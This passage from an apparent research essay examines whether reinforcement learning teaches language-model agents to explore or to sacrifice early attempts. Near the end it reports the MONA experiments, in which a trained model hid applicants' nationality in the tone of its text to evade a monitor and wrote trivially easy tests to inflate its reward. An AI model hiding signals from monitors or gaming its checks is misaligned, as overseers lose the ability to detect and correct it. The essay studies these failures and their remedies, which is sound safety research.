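Regret is a fairer basis for selection than the rewards a player received, because it uses each button's true average payoff, so a lucky payout from a bad button doesn't make the game look better. But selecting for low regret can still favor a lucky choice. A player who picks one of five buttons at random and never changes has zero regret in one game out of five. In ten such games, there is an 89 per cent chance that at least one has zero regret. A player who tests all five buttons always has some regret, even if testing them is the better strategy on average.

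Keeping only the game with the lowest regret on each bandit would often teach the model to commit without testing. PAPRIKA's preference for the fastest win has a similar bias. Averaging regret over many games played with the same strategy would reduce the problem, because the average would include the games where a hasty player chose the wrong button.

### What fewer turns can show

Part of PAPRIKA's evidence of better exploration is that the trained Llama model used fewer turns in the games, on average, than the original at all three sampling temperatures that Tajwar and colleagues tested. They left out the bandit game because its length is fixed. They interpret the shorter games as a sign that the model chose better actions along the way.

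A model can also lower its average number of turns by winning more often. In the training curriculum for twenty questions, a failed game counted as 20 turns. Suppose the average uses the same rule and every win takes ten turns. A model that wins 40 per cent of its games then averages 16 turns, while one that wins 59 per cent averages 14.1, although its wins are no faster. If failed games instead count at their actual length, a model can lower its average by losing quickly, for example by hitting a mine early in Minesweeper.

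Even when the model really does win in fewer turns, the turn count doesn't show which turns improved. The model may have asked better opening questions, drawn better conclusions in the middle of the game, or recognised sooner that it had enough information to guess. Only better opening questions would be evidence that it uses early turns differently.

Another example from Tajwar and colleagues shows how hard these explanations are to separate. The hidden concept is "prime numbers". The original Llama first asks whether the concept exists in the real world, and the simulated environment answers yes. The trained model asks whether it exists in the physical world, and the answer is no. The original then asks about living things, geographical features and the weather, while the trained model asks about abstract ideas and wins on its eighth turn. The trained model's first question is clearer,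 but both questions seek much the same information. Much of the difference between the two games comes from the replies that followed.

Swapping the models partway through a game would give a clearer answer. The trained model could ask the first five questions and the original could finish the game, and then they could switch roles. If the trained model's early questions helped the original win more often, the improvement couldn't come from the trained model's own deductions. The medical tests by Kriz and colleagues and by Echarghaoui and colleagues partly do this, because one model asks the questions and another makes the diagnosis, but they measure the whole set of questions rather than just the early ones.

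PAPRIKA's training favors the fastest win, so it also discourages unnecessary exploration. Tajwar and colleagues intend this, since they want the model to gather only the information it needs to solve the task. Asking fewer questions after training may therefore be an improvement, but judging that requires knowing what information the model still needed when it stopped asking.

### Following instructions to explore

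Better exploration after training could also mean that the model has become better at following the prompt, because PAPRIKA's prompts often include instructions for the behaviour the researchers want to measure. In the bandit task, the instructions are to "strategically choose buttons at each time step to collect information". In customer service, they are to ask targeted questions and refine them strategically. In murder mystery, they are to gather enough evidence before accusing anyone and not to focus on one character too early.

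The original and trained models received the same instructions, so the comparison is fair. The improvement shows that training helped the model play well under those instructions, but the model might explore less without them. Testing on a game left out of training doesn't rule this out, because that game's prompt includes instructions for similar behaviour. The model's IFEval score barely changed, so training didn't make it much better at following instructions in general, but it may have learned how to carry out this particular kind of instruction.

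The bandit studies have this problem too. Schmied and colleagues' prompt tells the model that it is a "bandit algorithm", and Nie and colleagues' clothing prompt describes an assistant powered by one. A model trained on text about bandit algorithms could treat this as a hint to explore.

Instructions alone may not be enough, however. Schmied and colleagues asked the untrained 27-billion-parameter Gemma model to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate each button's score and act on the result. The model identified the right button in 87 per cent of cases. In those cases, it pressed that button only 21 per cent of the time, and 58 per cent of the time it pressed the highest-scoring button among those it had already tried.

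The model therefore often failed to act on a strategy it could describe correctly. Training could fix this by teaching a model to carry out instructions it already understands. That would be useful, but it wouldn't give the model a disposition to explore without being asked.

### A test with neutral prompts

A simple bandit task could separate these possibilities. One button is known to pay 0.6 points on every press. A new button pays either 1 point every time or nothing every time, with equal probability. The prompt would give only these rules, the number of presses left and the goal of earning as many points as possible, without mentioning strategy, exploration or bandit algorithms.

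The table gives the average total reward for trying the new button now, compared with never trying it. A player who tries it uses the better button afterwards. In the last case, the new button's payoff is drawn again before every press, so one result doesn't help predict the next.

| Situation | Try the new button now | Never try it | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 presses left | 7.7 | 6.0 | New button |
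| 2 presses left | 1.3 | 1.2 | New button |
| 1 press left | 0.5 | 0.6 | Known button |
| 10 presses left, payoff redrawn each time | 5.9 | 6.0 | Known button |

A model that values information for its later use would try the new button in the first two cases but not in the last two. A model with a habit of trying new things would choose it every time, and so would UCB if it treated the new button as untried. A greedy model that avoided the risk would always choose the known button. Since some reward differences are small, the researchers should count choices rather than points.

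Researchers would need to test the original and trained versions of the same model, both with the neutral prompt and with one that encourages exploration. If the trained version made better choices only when the prompt encouraged it to explore, the training would mainly have improved how it follows instructions. If it also did better with the neutral prompt, and adjusted its choices to the number of button presses left, that would be evidence of a disposition to spend early turns in an episode for a later payoff. Testing it on several unfamiliar games would help rule out that it had memorised a rule for bandits.

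Some experiments already cover parts of this test. Krishnamurthy and colleagues varied the prompt without further training the models, and GPT-4 succeeded in only one set-up, which included a hint to explore. This shows that the prompt matters, but they didn't measure the effect of training.

Li and colleagues' work on clarifying questions partly tests whether a trained model asks for information it doesn't need. Their trained Qwen2.5-7B asked questions far more often when a request was ambiguous than when it was clear. But even though its training penalised needless questions, it asked many more of them than a version rewarded only for correct answers.

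The clearest example of a model giving up an immediate gain within an episode is still the diagnostic task from Kriz and colleagues, in which Qwen3-0.6B learned to start with a test that was useful only for choosing later ones. This is strong evidence that training can teach a very small model to do this in a task it has practised. Varying the number of tests the model can run would show whether it learned when the sacrifice is worthwhile or simply which test to run first, because the same first test would be useless if it could run only one.

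## Does the training teach a model to give up a whole attempt, or a whole task, for a later one?

A model that uses an early turn to ask a question can still win the same episode, but giving up a whole attempt means accepting a failure in order to do better next time. If training over several attempts teaches a model to do this, it should do worse on its first attempt than a model trained to win in one attempt, and better on later ones. Jiang and colleagues found this pattern with LaMer in two of their three main tasks.

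### A weaker start in two tasks

The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B had solved by each attempt. GiGPO is again the ordinary reinforcement learning method, without access to earlier attempts.

| Task | Training | First attempt | Within two attempts | Within three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | GiGPO | 41.6 | 43.6 | 44.1 |
| Sokoban | LaMer | 42.4 | 52.0 | 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | GiGPO | 52.0 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
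| MineSweeper | LaMer | 44.1 | 66.4 | 74.4 |
| Webshop | GiGPO | 73.4 | 74.6 | 75.2 |
| Webshop | LaMer | 67.8 | 84.4 | 89.1 |

On the first attempt, LaMer was 8 points behind GiGPO on MineSweeper and 6 points behind on Webshop, but it overtook GiGPO with the second attempt. On Sokoban, it was slightly ahead from the start. The percentages are all consistent with 512 test games per task, which would mean LaMer won 40 fewer first attempts than GiGPO on MineSweeper, 29 fewer on Webshop, and four more on Sokoban. Luck in the test games is unlikely to explain the gap on MineSweeper, but two training runs of the same method could also differ by several points.

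A model can improve after its first attempt without having sacrificed that attempt. Suppose a game of MineSweeper comes down to two unopened squares, one of which hides a mine. The player has an even chance of winning the first attempt and will always win the second, because the mine is still in the same place. This player does as well as possible on both attempts. Only the lower score on the first attempt suggests that the model might be giving up that attempt to succeed later.

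### What could explain the weaker start

Jiang and colleagues conclude that the model learned to explore in early attempts and then correct its mistakes. The differences between tasks give this some support, because LaMer lost nothing at the start on Sokoban, the only one of the three that hides no information. On Webshop, for instance, a model with attempts left could buy a plausible product to find out whether it was the right one. LaMer's objective can reward this plan, although the default discount was close to the break-even point in the earlier example with two plans.

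However, the printed prompts don't tell the model that it has more than one attempt. On the first attempt, the space for past reflections is empty, so the model can't tell whether two more attempts will follow or none. At most, it may have learned a habit of probing during training, when a second attempt followed every failed first one.

The habit could also be plain carelessness. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives no credit for a failed attempt. A model trained with LaMer won about 40 per cent of the MineSweeper boards it retried after failing, and the moves in the failed attempt get 6 of the 10 points for such a win. At that rate, a failed first attempt receives an average of 2.4 points from the second attempt alone. Failing therefore loses the model less reward than in ordinary training, so training does less to discourage the mistakes that cause it, whether or not they reveal anything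 useful.

LaMer also gets less practice at first attempts. In each update, all 24 of GiGPO's attempts at a task are first attempts, compared with eight of LaMer's. In LaMer's other attempts, the model already has notes on the same board or product. Training GiGPO with only eight attempts per task would show how much this matters. The same imbalance did no harm on Sokoban, which counts against this explanation. With Llama-3.1-8B, LaMer also won more first attempts on MineSweeper than GiGPO did, 47.7 per cent against 39.1.

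The Llama result fits just as poorly with the idea that LaMer teaches a model to sacrifice first attempts. That model also improved a good deal over three attempts, but it did not start out weaker.

The model may also have come to depend on its written reflections. In second and third attempts, it can follow a plan from its reflection. In a first attempt it has no reflection to use, and training may have made it worse at planning without one. Researchers could check by asking the model to write a plan before its first attempt, in the same format as its later reflections. If the first-attempt score then rose to GiGPO's level, the missing reflection would be a likely cause.

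If the LaMer model's first attempts are deliberate probes, records of them should also be unusually useful. To test this, researchers could collect failed first attempts by the LaMer and GiGPO models on the same boards, give each record to a third model, and count how often that model wins. If LaMer's records helped no more than GiGPO's, its first attempts would be worse without being more informative.

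The cleanest comparison would use two LaMer models, one with the usual cross-episode discount and one with a discount of zero. Both would have the same number of first attempts in training and the same access to notes, but only the model with the usual discount would get credit in its first attempt for a later success. Xiao and colleagues ran this kind of comparison for search and found a small benefit in the final answers, but the first answers matter more for judging whether a model sacrifices one attempt for a later one.

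Yang and colleagues are more confident that their method, MAGE, produces deliberate probing. They say MAGE gives the model no incentive to do well in the first two episodes, where it may fall behind other methods, and they cite its slow start on Sokoban as evidence. But a Sokoban board has no hidden information for a probe to reveal, and MAGE's discounted credit still rewards success in the first episode. The slow start might equally come from weak early play that the model corrects in later attempts.

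### Telling the model how many attempts it has

A more decisive test would be to tell the same trained model either that it has one attempt or that it has three, and compare its first attempts. The boards and the rest of the prompt would stay the same. A model that gives up early success for later attempts should win more first attempts when told it has only one. If the explanation is instead lack of practice or dependence on notes, there should be no difference, since neither depends on the number in the prompt.

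A model that always probes would also show no difference, so the researchers would need to check what the model learns from its first attempts as well as how many succeed. They should give the same two prompts to the untrained model and the GiGPO-trained model, because "you have only one attempt" might make any model more careful. The prompt also shouldn't recommend exploring, or the test would partly measure how well the model follows instructions.

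MineSweeper isn't ideal for this test because each safe move both provides information and brings the player closer to winning. A better game would force a choice between the two. For example, a prize could be in one of four boxes and stay there for the whole trial. The model would get one action per attempt, either opening a box or reading a note that names the right one. The table shows the chance of winning within the attempts allowed.

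| Attempts allowed | Open a different box each time | Read the note first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% |
| 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 3 | 75% | 100% |

With three attempts, reading the note first is also the better plan under LaMer's discounted objective, scoring 0.60 against 0.49. A model that gives up its first attempt to read the note because later attempts can use it will open a box instead when it has only one attempt, whereas a model that has only learned a habit will still read the note.

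Jiang and colleagues didn't run a test of this kind, and their model might do badly on one simply because its training prompts never gave the number of attempts, so it might ignore that number in a test. Lin and colleagues do tell ORBIT's models that they will face the same task over several episodes, but the message is the same in every trial. For a fairer test, researchers could first train a model on a mixture of trials with one, two and three attempts, giving the number in every prompt. They could then check whether the model adjusts its first attempt to the number given in games it hasn't practised.

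### Why success on one task earns nothing for another

The evidence on attempts is mixed, but LaMer and ORBIT do at least reward a model for giving up an attempt that helps a later one. None of the main training methods rewards it for giving up a task to do better on a different one. ORBIT's use of GRPO shows why. If a model plays $K$ trials on task $M$ and trial $k$ earns the reward $R_k(M)$, its advantage is

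$$A_k = R_k(M)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}R_j(M).$$

Every reward in this formula comes from the same task. Preference learning in PAPRIKA has the same limit, because both episodes in a pair come from one task. LaMer likewise stops adding up reward when the trial ends. The model starts each new task with an empty record, so it normally couldn't use what it learned from the previous one.

Suppose a support agent makes four attempts at one customer's problem, and three succeed. In the fourth, the agent runs out of turns because it performs tests that could help only the next customer. That attempt has an advantage of $0-0.75=-0.75$, so training makes those tests less likely. Even if the agent can keep its notes and they make all four attempts at the next customer's problem succeed, each of those attempts has an advantage of $1-1=0$. The advantages don't reflect the benefit of the notes because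 all four attempts share it, and the formula cannot credit the earlier tests.

This rules out a direct reward for sacrificing tasks, but the model might still learn to do it. All the tasks train the same weights, so a model that learns to give up immediate reward for later reward within a trial might do the same in other situations. The only way to find out is to observe what it does when one task affects the next.

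Tajwar and colleagues' curriculum for PAPRIKA favours words on which the model's results vary, so the model's performance does influence which tasks come next. A model that sometimes failed easy words on purpose would make its results on them more variable and could receive more easy words later. But the choice of words is not part of the loss, so a deliberate failure gets no credit for the words that follow. Such a failure could enter the preference data only as the losing episode in a pair, and training on that pair would make it less likely.

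Other arrangements could reward the sacrifice. If an agent kept notes from one customer to the next and its reward covered a whole day's work, it could be rewarded for running tests that the morning's repairs didn't need but that made the afternoon's repairs quicker. Notes aren't necessary if the environment persists, as it does when an agent works on the same program every day and each change affects the next job.

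Selection between models is a less obvious way to produce a model that gives up one task for a later one. A company might train several versions of an agent, compare their results over six months and keep the best. Even if the training rewarded each job separately, this comparison would favour a version that did worse on some jobs but gained more on later ones within the six months.

### A game against one's own past

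Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, built a small game to test which learning methods give up present reward in a persistent environment. The game is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Here the learner plays against its own choice from the previous round, which it can't see. The table shows the learner's reward.

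| Choice in the previous round | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 points to the current round's reward but subtracts 1 point from the next round's. A player who always defects therefore averages −0.5 per round, while one who always cooperates averages 0. Krueger and colleagues set the learners' discount factor to zero, which should make them ignore later rounds. A learner passes the test if it mostly defects, as intended, and fails if it mostly cooperates.

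The learners were tiny, and in the main experiments a single adjustable number determined the chance of defecting. With a basic reinforcement learning method, they almost never cooperated. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of the best 20 per cent. With this addition, learners in large populations often cooperated, even though each still learned with a discount of zero.

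The selection step explains the change, because it compares the learners' scores regardless of how they came about. A learner that usually cooperates tends to score about 0 and one that usually defects about −0.5, so copying the best performers spreads cooperation. More frequent selection and larger populations made failures of the test more common. Selection had this effect even when it happened after every round, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous round.

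Q-learning failed without any selection between learners. It keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. In three of five runs, it went on cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. Its estimates didn't account for the previous choice. While the learner was mostly defecting, each defection usually followed another and earned −0.5, which lowered the estimate for defecting. While it was mostly cooperating, cooperation usually earned 0. The difference between the two estimates therefore came from the learner's earlier choices rather than from the actions themselves.

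Krueger and colleagues also tested a remedy, context swapping, which moves the learners between copies of the environment. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for whichever learner takes its place. The effect is easy to see with one constant cooperator and one constant defector:

| Learner | Reward per round in its own copy | Reward per round when they swap every round |
|---|---|---|
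| Always cooperates | 0 | −1 |
| Always defects | −0.5 | 0.5 |

Selection copies the defector instead of the cooperator when swapping is used. In the experiments, swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level seen without selection. The main exception was a population of ten learners with selection after every round, which still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time.

Swapping worked much less well in a more complicated simulation of a news service. Showing an article increases a simulated user's interest in its topic, and users who dislike what they see tend to stop using the service. The system was meant to predict clicks, but it could also do better if users became more predictable. With population-based training, its accuracy improved faster and users' interests changed more. The extra change appeared only among systems with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Krueger and colleagues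 conclude that the news service needs a different remedy.

These experiments show that a procedure for choosing between learners can reward a sacrifice that each learner's own training ignores. They provide little evidence of how strong the effect would be for language models. The failures were common when selection was frequent and involved many learners, whereas a company that compares three versions of a support agent twice a year selects from far fewer learners, and far less often.

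A test with language models could use a help desk where every request concerns the same computer. For each request, the agent could choose a quick repair that leaves the settings disordered or a slower one that makes later requests easier. It would earn a separate reward for each request, with a deduction for time. Researchers could train one copy of the model on a computer that keeps its settings and another on one that resets after each request, then count the slow repairs each copy makes. They could also count the slow repairs made by a third copy, chosen from many for its total reward over a month, to measure the effect of selection.

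### Why overseers might want less foresight

Credit for later success can teach a model to ask a useful question, but it can also reinforce an early action that helps the model cheat later. This kind of cheating is called reward hacking, which means getting a high reward in a way the designer wouldn't want. It's harder to notice when it takes several steps, because each step may look harmless.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method of preventing this, which they call Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Instead of adding up discounted future rewards, the agent learns to maximise

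$$r^I_t+r^A_t ,$$

where $r^I_t$ is the immediate reward for step $t$ and $r^A_t$ is an overseer's estimate of how much that step will help later. The agent is myopic about turns, since no reward from a later turn reaches the present one. It can still learn to plan ahead, but only through steps whose value the overseer recognises in advance.

In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had to decide on invented loan applications without considering the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote each application to leave nationality out, then made a decision from the rewritten text alone. A second copy of the model monitored the text and penalised any mention of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the rewarded decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. The model could therefore get more reward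 by secretly including nationality in its rewritten text.

Ordinary reinforcement learning produced this behaviour. The trained model scored higher than is possible without knowing the nationality, yet its penalties from the monitor stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. In one pair of applications, a Welsh teacher and an English teacher both had an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The model described the Welsh teacher's finances favourably and the English teacher's as needing careful consideration.

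The model trained with MONA received the same rewards for each step, but the reward for the final decision didn't count towards the rewriting. It reached roughly the best score possible without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, its performance hardly changed, while the ordinary model's fell sharply. The pattern held across five training runs for each method.

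In one run, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model earned more for mentioning nationality openly. The ordinary model still hid it in the tone. Farquhar and colleagues think Gemini already tended to avoid mentioning nationality, which would have shaped what it tried during training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that credit from a later step can teach a hidden code, but weaker evidence that the model learned the code to escape the monitor.

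The source of the approval also matters. In another version, the researchers had a frozen copy of the model make the final decision and used the result to score the rewriting step. The model again learned to signal nationality, this time to the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval has to depend on whether a step looks sensible to the overseer, not on its outcome. LaMer instead uses outcomes, since it credits a first attempt for success in the second.

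Expected information gain is similar to MONA's approach because it scores a question before the reply arrives, and a person can check whether the question splits the remaining answers evenly. One-step expected information gain gives no credit to the opening test in Kriz and colleagues' diagnostic task, but an overseer who knew how the tests worked could approve that test. MONA's ability to reward steps that help later is therefore limited by the overseer's understanding as well as by the number of steps it looks ahead.

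This limit is the method's main drawback. Farquhar and colleagues say that, almost by definition, MONA will earn less reward than ordinary reinforcement learning. Their example is a move that AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, made against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a blunder and later judged it brilliant. An overseer who thought it was a blunder wouldn't have approved it, so MONA could hardly have taught a model to play it.

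However, a model that earns less reward can still do better work. In a programming experiment, the model first wrote ten tests and then the code to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, which earned a high reward for poor code. With MONA, it earned less reward but wrote better code, according to separate tests. Most of the extra reward from looking ahead in these experiments came from cheating, so the experiments don't measure how much performance MONA would lose on a task where the designer wants the model to look ahead, such as troubleshooting.

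A small grid game gives some idea of how limiting an agent's foresight affects its performance. The agent should push one block into a hole, but it can earn more by blocking a camera and pushing in two. An agent that looked only one step ahead did the task properly when approval was accurate, but had to look further ahead to succeed when approval was very inaccurate. When it looked too far ahead, it cheated. Even with poor approval, some intermediate horizon worked well, so designers don't have to choose between a single step and the whole episode.

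In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues thought that systems at the time probably didn't need MONA, and they recommended trying better monitoring first. They expected monitoring to become inadequate as systems grew more capable, because an advanced system can learn to hide unwanted behaviour instead of avoiding it.

### The case for agents that look ahead

An agent that ignores everything after the present turn would be of little use for most work where information is missing. It would have no reason to ask which lights on the router are on, because asking doesn't repair anything. Lin and colleagues make a similar argument about attempts. In their example, an agent has to use a company's unfamiliar software. In the first attempt, it finds out what the tools accept and how often it may call them. In the second, it corrects its errors, and in the third it does the job reliably. An agent that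 treated every attempt as its only one would miss much of this improvement.

Krueger and colleagues also don't regard influence over future tasks as bad in itself. A system that warns drivers of collisions changes the situations it will face later, as its designers want, because drivers who heed it have fewer accidents. But the designers of a news service don't want it to improve its score by making its readers more predictable.

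Whether giving up an attempt is acceptable depends partly on the consequences of failing. In the Webshop results, LaMer failed about six more first attempts per 100 tasks than GiGPO, but after three attempts it had left 11 unsolved, compared with GiGPO's 25. This is clearly a good exchange in a simulation, but in a real shop some of the extra failures could be wrong purchases that someone has to pay for and return. A customer might accept a few of those to get the right item, but might reasonably want to be asked first.

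Giving up a whole task is harder to defend when it hurts one person to benefit another, as when a customer sits through tests that help only later customers. A company can let an agent be patient with one customer's problem and still discourage it from sacrificing one customer's interests for another's. It can reward each case separately, clear the agent's notes between customers, reset whatever the agent can change, and compare versions on unrelated cases. But an agent without notes has to relearn with each customer that a certain router shows a green light even when the connection is down.
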